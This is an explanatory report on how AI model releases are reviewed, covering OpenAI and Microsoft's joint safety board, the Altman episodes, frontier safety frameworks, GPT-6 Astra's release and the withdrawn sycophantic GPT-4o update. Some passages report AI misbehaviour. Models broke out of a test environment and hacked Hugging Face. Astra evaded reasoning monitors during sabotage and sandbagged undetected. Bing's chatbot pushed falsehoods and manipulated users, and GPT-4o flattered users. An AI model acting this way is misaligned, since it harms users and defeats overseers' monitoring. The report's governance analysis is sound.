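Microsoft (2023) described the joint board in a policy paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. They agreed on "capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model had to go to the board before it was first released or used in a product. Teams at both companies prepared files on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product that used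 the model.

The joint board therefore judged a model largely from what others had written about it, so its judgment depended on the quality of their testing. One of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release recalls, in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, that the group had only about 30 members, that half of them were engaged, and that most had little or no skill at writing prompts. This is one participant's impression of one part of the testing, and Microsoft called its own work with OpenAI extensive. But if the impression is right, the joint board could have followed its procedure perfectly and still known rather little about GPT-4.

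Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were, who sat on the joint board or how its members reached a decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a particular model needed approval, or whether the people judging it also wanted to release it. OpenAI (2025) says it has since added an internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its directors.

### Three features of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The winter before, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, according to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. Helen Toner, a director and an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Hagey's account.

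The New Yorker published its own investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in April 2026. In its account, the misstatement came to light when a director asked for documentation of the approvals. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* describes the claim as being about GPT-4 as a whole, whereas Hagey describes three separate features. The difference matters because reviewers can approve a model and still object to how a company plans to use it.

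Altman may have known that two approvals were missing, or he may have heard that the joint board had approved something and assumed that this covered all three. The directors could not tell which, but it made little difference for their purposes, because either way they believed that the two missing approvals had been given.

Toner asked for evidence she could verify, as Aghion and Tirole's model recommends for a superior who knows less than her subordinate. This also took little effort. Only one of the three features had been approved, so the documents for one feature picked at random would have revealed a problem two times out of three, and the documents for any two would always have revealed one.

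So the directors caught the error, but only after they had accepted Altman's assurance. It is harder to say whether the control on releases held, because it is unclear whether OpenAI ever offered the two other features without approval. If it didn't, the joint board was still controlling releases, and only the report to the directors was false.

Directors with other jobs can't ask for the papers behind everything a chief executive tells them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and always had a harmless-sounding explanation (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

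Fama and Jensen proposed that a board hear from several top managers and protect the ones who talk. OpenAI's directors eventually heard from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. But Hagey reports that Altman had brought a human resources representative to his one-on-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the directors (Al-Sibai retells this in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*). If that is accurate, the directors nearly lost Murati as a source before they heard from her.

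### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who did not know they were using it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites a New Yorker report that the joint board had not approved the test and that OpenAI had advised against it.

According to Hagey, Altman did not tell the directors about the test. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally from an employee. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the review had been "completely ignored".

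The control failed here. The joint board was supposed to give its approval before the first release, and a later review can't protect people who have already used the model. The board relied on each company to submit its plans and apparently had no way to stop a company that didn't.

Asking for documents, as Toner had done, would probably not have helped in the Indian case. Toner could compare Altman's claim with the approvals on file, but here nobody had claimed an approval, and there were no papers because no review had taken place. A director going through the joint board's files would have found only the models that somebody had submitted. To notice the gap, she would have needed to compare those files with a separate list of every model in use, including those running on Microsoft's side.

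People disagree about who was responsible. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test and didn't inform the directors of the breach. If OpenAI had advised against the test, as The New Yorker reports, the decision to go ahead looks more like Microsoft's. Altman could still have told the directors about it, so that part of the criticism doesn't depend on who made the decision.

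Microsoft has given several accounts of its testing in India. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may be true, but it doesn't rule out a later test of GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, afterwards denied that the company had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, but Microsoft then confirmed that it had, Madhyamam reports. The company's October 2023 policy paper lists GPT-4 among the models that the joint board had reviewed. The paper gives no date for the review, so this can be true even if the review came after the test, though an outsider would naturally assume it came before.

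#### How much the breach mattered

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the Indian test at the trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she was concerned about the precedent, though she said the model itself was not a huge risk. She wanted the company to have safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" before the technology became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

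The test has a reasonable defence, because releasing a product to a limited group first is a common way to find its faults. Microsoft's policy paper lists gradual release among the safety measures for Bing's chatbot. If GPT-4 was fairly harmless, the companies could have learned more from a small test than from another month of paperwork.

But the companies had agreed that the joint board would decide whether a model was safe enough to release. If a team can skip the review whenever it believes the risk is low, the review will cover only the models that the team already worries about. A test that ends without serious harm also makes it easier to justify skipping the next review, as happened with the shuttle's O-rings.

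Zvi puts the risk higher than Campbell does. Conversations with the chatbot, code-named Sydney, ended up in the training data for later models, and he thinks this may have permanently affected those models. That is speculative, but when Microsoft opened the chatbot to the wider public in February 2023, it insisted on false information and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft to go slowly, according to Warren in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*. These failures were more embarrassing than dangerous, which fits Campbell's view of the model, but they also suggest that a review would have had problems to find.

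### The claimed legal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

The third episode is the only one in which the person who received the assurance has described it under oath. In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the joint board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

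Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. She testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the joint board. Press accounts, including The New Yorker's, identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4.

By her account, the control worked. It worked because Murati knew whom to ask and had the authority to send the model for review whatever the answer. A junior engineer who heard that the chief executive had already cleared something with the lawyers would have found it much harder to call the general counsel and check.

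Skipping the review might have been defensible in itself. Zvi, otherwise very critical of Altman, calls the idea "not crazy" and objects to the false statement about the lawyers. The joint board had already reviewed GPT-4, and a new version might not have crossed another capability threshold. But somebody has to examine a change to know that it is minor, and Boeing's description of MCAS as a minor modification shows the danger of assuming so.

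An accurate legal opinion would not have settled this either, because lawyers can say whether the companies' rules require a review but not whether the model is safe without one. Mulloy's reasoning about the cold before the Challenger launch also addressed what the rules required without establishing that the launch was safe.

#### Was the model released without review?

The day after the court played Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued to the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reports. The claim that it was released without a review conflicts with Murati's testimony, if she was talking about the same model.

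Molo made the claim while questioning David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Asked to assume that Molo's description was accurate, Schizer said that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer supports Campbell's point about precedent, but it is not evidence that the release happened as Molo described. Murati's account is better evidence because she was describing her own actions.

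#### How independent the accounts are

Several sources describe the legal exemption, but they are less independent than they look, because the press accounts, like Murati's own testimony, are based on her files. Hagey describes a screenshot, supplied by Murati, from Slack, the company's messaging system, in which Altman claimed that a lawyer had said no review was necessary. The New Yorker draws on memos by Sutskever, which quote the general counsel as "confused where sam got that impression". Those memos relied heavily on material from Murati.

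Her role in Altman's dismissal complicates matters further. The directors fired him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Murati interim chief executive. She then backed his return and was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding it (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). She now runs a competing company, which gives her a possible motive to damage OpenAI.

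However, she testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A message in Altman's own words would also be good evidence of what he told her, whoever passed it on. It would be weaker evidence that he lied, since he could have misunderstood an earlier conversation with a lawyer.

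### The replies and the verdict

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His general answer doesn't explain what he had heard from the legal department or why he thought the joint board had approved the GPT-4 features.

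OpenAI's official position is based on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In a summary published in March 2024, the company attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also said that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*).

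That last finding does not necessarily conflict with the three episodes, since a director can think that a model is safe and still object to being told that it passed a review when it didn't. Toner has also denied that the directors fired Altman out of fear of a technical advance. At the trial she described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. The summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust, so it neither confirms nor refutes the accounts of what Altman said about the joint board.

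The trial did not settle the matter either. In closing arguments, a lawyer for Musk attacked Altman's credibility, while one of OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had waited too long to sue (GDN Online). The jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The decision was unanimous and based on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim (news summary in FeedBagel, *Elon Musk's combative cross-examination undermines his court testimony*). The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors.

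## Who approves a model release at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's written procedure, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence first but can only recommend. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a second officer, and Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

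Each company wrote its own release rules. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies commonly promise both internal and external oversight, though their approaches differ. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a difficult test of OpenAI's rules because it was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity.

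### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks whether a model could contribute to such harm by helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research. A model that significantly increases an existing risk reaches the High threshold and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that creates a new kind of threat reaches the Critical threshold and needs safeguards during development as well. The framework doesn't cover lesser harms, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

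| Stage | Who | What they work from | What the framework leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI staff, sometimes with outsiders | Raw results | Which team is responsible |
| Reporting | OpenAI staff | Raw results, which they compile into reports | Who writes and signs the reports |
| Review | Safety Advisory Group | The reports and "all other relevant materials" | Whether members look at raw results |
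| Decision | Chief executive or a designated person | The group's recommendation and reasons | Whether the decider must read the reports |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee of the board | "Visibility into processes", plus any reports it asks for | Whether it must review a release beforehand |

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Scores set in advance indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can accept the evidence, ask for deeper testing or recommend more safeguards. It can also seek independent expert opinions.

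The group therefore does most of the screening for the chief executive. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it could hold considerable real authority. But its formal position is weak. Leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The chief executive can decline to renew a member who gives unwelcome advice, so the group lacks the protection that Fama and Jensen wanted for a board's informants.

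Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. According to the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by never finishing its review. Preventing this is reasonable, but a deadline for the group's advice would have prevented it too. The clause lets leadership skip the review entirely, even when the situation is not urgent.

OpenAI must document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees, but not the public, have the right to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. This makes an override harder to hide, because an employee who saw that the group had advised against a release could raise it internally.

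The committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision, but neither is required to approve one beforehand. The board could make OpenAI withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it could not undo what users had already done with the model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical commentary on OpenAI's restructuring, describes warning signs that the nonprofit behind the company may not be overseeing it as independently as intended.

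#### The fast track and other exceptions

Under the framework's "Fast-track" clause, if a risk of severe harm develops suddenly, OpenAI can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. Unlike the British priority lane, the clause speeds up the response to a danger rather than the approval of a release.

Releases can escape review more easily through the rules on what the framework covers. It covers new frontier models for outside users and significant new features that make an existing report out of date. It also covers incremental updates if their abilities increase "unexpectedly" and significantly, but someone has to notice the increase first. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, which would at least have given Mira Murati an obvious place to take her question about GPT-4 Turbo, though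 someone still has to bring such cases to the group.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

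#### Who does the testing

The information in the first row of the table was publicly disputed in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays both that report and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects.

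Specialists may well test their own subjects better, but somebody has to put their results together to catch a danger that involves two subjects. The FAA's engineers and test pilots failed to do this with MCAS. At OpenAI that job presumably falls to Jain or to the Safety Advisory Group.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down). It defines three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

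The document also makes one OpenAI company legally responsible for compliance in the United States and another, in Ireland, for compliance in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks in the EU. The legal department manages changes to the document, and the board committee and the Irish directors receive the important ones "for oversight".

The document doesn't change who approves a release. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for that, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. It adds one useful duty, to document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. If the FAA's engineer had written down such conditions for MCAS, somebody might have reopened the approval when Boeing changed the software.

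### Anthropic's two deciders and Google DeepMind's councils

OpenAI acknowledges that its pair of reports parallels Anthropic's. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff sent the reports to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decided whether to release the model. Before releasing it, they had to share their decision, the underlying capability report and any internal or external feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

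Anthropic's decision-makers and the people overseeing them therefore received the full reports. This is better than having only an advisory group's recommendation, though even a full report includes only some of the raw results. The policy required the two officers to inform the board but not to get its consent.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped its promise to hold back training whenever adequate safeguards were not ready, and replaced it with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outside experts review those reports in some circumstances, so Anthropic's reasoning is then read by people who do not work for the chief executive. However, these reviewers can only criticise a release that the policy no longer forbids.

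Google DeepMind names councils, while OpenAI and Anthropic name officers. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires a response plan when a model's test results reach a warning level. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council then review and approve the plan. The framework lists these councils as examples, so an outsider can't tell which of them must approve a particular model, or what happens if they disagree. In September 2025, a revision extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

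Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models says the Responsibility and Safety Council makes release decisions after reviewing results from tests by staff outside the development team. Those testers gave the developers only general findings and withheld the test questions, so that nobody could train the model to pass them. This removes one source of dependence between the people who build a model and the people who check it, though both groups still work for the same company.

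### What OpenAI did about Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased system. Experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models might already have reached the category where OpenAI's policy required a pause.

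OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. Its dated announcements give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller-scale training continued |
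| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened security before it had proof that Astra was dangerous, because it could not rule out the danger. This is the right approach for a safety review. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had been expected to prove that the O-rings would fail.

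#### Whether development halted

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that is Critical for cybersecurity until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard. Its list of required security practices is for High models, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

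That update did not come in time for Astra, so the halt rule applied to it as written. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, links to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI did not follow it if it is taken literally, because some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements and continued in August. The two-week pause does not show that OpenAI followed it, because the pause covered only certain training and OpenAI describes it as a response to the Hugging Face incident.

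OpenAI has a plausible defence. The rule requires a halt only until the safeguards have been specified, and on 7 August the company listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. If that list counts as specifying the safeguards, the halt could have ended on the day it began. OpenAI could also argue that the rule did not apply until it confirmed the rating on 1 September. But the Frontier Governance Framework describes OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out, so the rule would have applied from 7 August or slightly earlier.

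The problem with the first defence is that OpenAI's announcements don't identify the list as the Critical standard or name anyone who approved it as one. They also don't identify who allowed the large training run to restart on 28 August, four days before the company announced the Critical rating. The delays were real and, by OpenAI's account, expensive, but the company ended up deciding for itself what counted as a halt. If OpenAI had published a waiver, admitting that it had not yet written the standard and explaining why some work should continue, its decision would have been easier to judge.

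#### What the deciders and the public saw

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The public received a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers. The card's account of the decision doesn't state the recommendation, name the person who decided, or mention any dissent or role for the board committee.

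The evidence behind the Critical rating can look different depending on what a summary includes. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. Two days before the system card appeared, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the successful attack without mentioning the earlier attempt on the less protected version.

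The omission was harmless here because the second attempt worked. If OpenAI had stopped after the first attempt, the same short description would have misled anyone relying on it.

Outside tests by Irregular, a security company, gave somewhat different results. Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's Critical rating relies on success against well-protected systems, so a decider who read only Irregular's results might have rated Astra High. The two sets of tests used different targets and conditions, and OpenAI sensibly went with the more worrying results. An executive needs to know that the results differed, which a one-line summary rating Astra Critical would not show.

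The evidence about safeguards had a more important gap. The announcement of 1 September said the safeguards were sufficient and named monitoring of the model's written reasoning as one of them, but it did not mention that Astra had become harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reported this. It said that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could sometimes do so while carrying out sabotage, and could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

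OpenAI considers the model's good behaviour the main protection and monitoring a second layer. Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. However, a model that can hide poor performance also makes test results less trustworthy, so the two layers are not fully independent. Whoever made the decision should have seen both findings together, but the published documents don't establish whether they did.

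OpenAI also announced that the safeguards were sufficient while it was still running a new round of attacks to test them. The system card reports that OpenAI's searches found further ways to get help with hacking, which the company then addressed. Four outside firms found no serious bypass. The early announcement may have done no harm, but Altman would have found it awkward to reverse if the last results had been bad.

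### Government review before release

Outside reviewers do not owe their jobs to OpenAI's leadership. The US government reviewed GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026, a step the Preparedness Framework does not require. In August OpenAI said it would also work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

Little is known about how such reviews work. SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) cites an Axios report from August that the government had completed a voluntary process but kept it private. Later reports suggested that some models might face a 30-day review using classified cyber tests, with openly available models exempt. This information is second-hand, and the process was still being developed.

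Classified tests could be valuable because OpenAI can't train a model on questions it has never seen, and because agencies know about attacks that companies don't. But in a voluntary process the government presumably can't stop a release, and outsiders can't learn what the reviewers examined because the tests are secret. A company could truthfully say that the government had tested its model, even if the testers had raised serious objections.

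### The Midas Project's complaint

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the companies choose most of the rules in these frameworks, they face less legal risk if they keep their commitments vague.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group says OpenAI promised to assess models using the risk tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework but published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra, and no loss-of-control assessment under that framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness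 Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The missing tier for cyberattacks matters little, because anyone who knows Astra's rating can work it out. Tier 3 in one framework is defined in almost the same words as Critical in the other. The same is true of the High rating for biological weapons, which matches Tier 2.

Loss of control is different, because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. Tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of the model's reasoning. OpenAI had published evidence that Astra could sometimes do this when told to, but it gave no tier, so readers could not tell whether "sometimes" was enough for Tier 2. The company could point out that the framework defining these tiers promises them only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers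 exploratory. That wording may protect OpenAI in court, but it is a weaker answer to the question of whether anybody made the assessment before Altman or his delegate approved the release.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Preparedness Framework requires a model rated High for cybersecurity to have safeguards against misbehavior before large-scale internal use. OpenAI argued that this applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune (2026)). The condition about independence appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but not in the column listing the required safeguards.

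Both readings are possible. But in each dispute, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied, and outsiders learned of its interpretation only after the model was released.

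## The release of GPT-4o and its withdrawn 2025 update

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and the launch was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. The model handled text, images and sound, and it became the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before the safety tests were complete. Almost a year later, the company released an update of the same model even though some of its expert testers thought something was off. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

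### A launch date before the results

The framework's original version had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored "high" in any of them until safeguards had brought the score down to "medium".

Three people familiar with the tests told The Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the Post's article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

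*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gives the figure as nine days, with some people working more than 20 hours a day. Its source said the safety teams pleaded with Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but told them this date could not move. Google was about to present its own AI products at a conference on 14 May, and the sources said OpenAI wanted to launch first. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. GPT-4o launched one day before Google's event, which fits the staff's account better.

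A member of OpenAI's preparedness team defended the tests to the Post, saying a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". He said the team had prepared by holding practice runs and lining up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders, under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

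### What a reviewer can say once the date is fixed

A tester who hasn't finished can normally ask for two more weeks, and the company can easily agree. Once a delay would mean cancelling a live broadcast, the same request needs a much stronger justification, and "we haven't finished looking" will probably not be enough. The tester can still report a clear danger, but a doubt that would earlier have led to more testing now has no practical effect, and the model passes. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior can refuse to sign until she sees proof, but only if she can wait.

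The fallback plan was a good idea because it gave reviewers something to recommend besides cancelling the launch. But it took effect only if the tests found something alarming, and unfinished tests might not. A stricter plan would have made the earlier version the default and allowed the new one only if its tests were complete by an agreed date.

Reviewers at the end of the chain also lose the most time when earlier work runs late. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

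According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety tests when it launched GPT-4o, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, and told colleagues that it might deserve a "high" rating. Under the framework, that rating would have blocked the release. OpenAI said the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests.

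OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, gives the official rating as "borderline medium". The company had compared political articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. The model's output was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI may well be right that the later tests were flawed, but it would have been better to settle this before the launch.

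Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model only after OpenAI had released its text version. METR tested it on 86 tasks and found that it was not significantly better than GPT-4 at acting autonomously. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results. More than 100 other outside testers worked until late June, but they concentrated on the speech features, which OpenAI had held back for testing.

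These results suggest that nothing dangerous got through because of the rush, and even the staff who complained had expected the model to pass. But if METR had found something alarming, the public would already have been using the model.

### Shorter tests in 2025

In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI described "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" (Bloomberg, 2024). Kahn and colleagues report that in September it released o1, a model designed for reasoning, over the objections of staff who thought it wasn't ready. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations.

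On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to assess its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. TechBriefly (2025) reports that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months.

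The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, since later testers knew better what to look for and could automate more of their tests. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". But a week of testing can easily miss a problem that takes two months of use to notice.

OpenAI also said that it tested "near final" versions of its models. This lets testers start earlier, but their results come from a slightly different model than the one the public gets, much as the FAA based some approvals on an earlier version of MCAS.

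### The reviews that the April update passed

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. Users immediately complained about its flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process took about a day.

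OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is unusually frank about the company's own review, including what the reviewers saw. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in The New York Times, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The table combines these accounts.

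| Stage | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Small-scale user trial | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
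| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these stages included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

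### A trial that rewarded the same flaw

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The April update added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

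People sometimes click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI trained the model partly on such clicks, which rewarded it for winning approval, and then judged the result with a trial that counted the same kind of clicks. The trial was therefore almost no independent check on sycophancy, even if different people did the clicking. It would have been a far better check on a fault that users dislike, such as broken code.

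### How "felt off" lost to the numbers

Before the launch, OpenAI had to decide whether "the subjective flags of the expert testers" were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI did not name the person who decided in either of its accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

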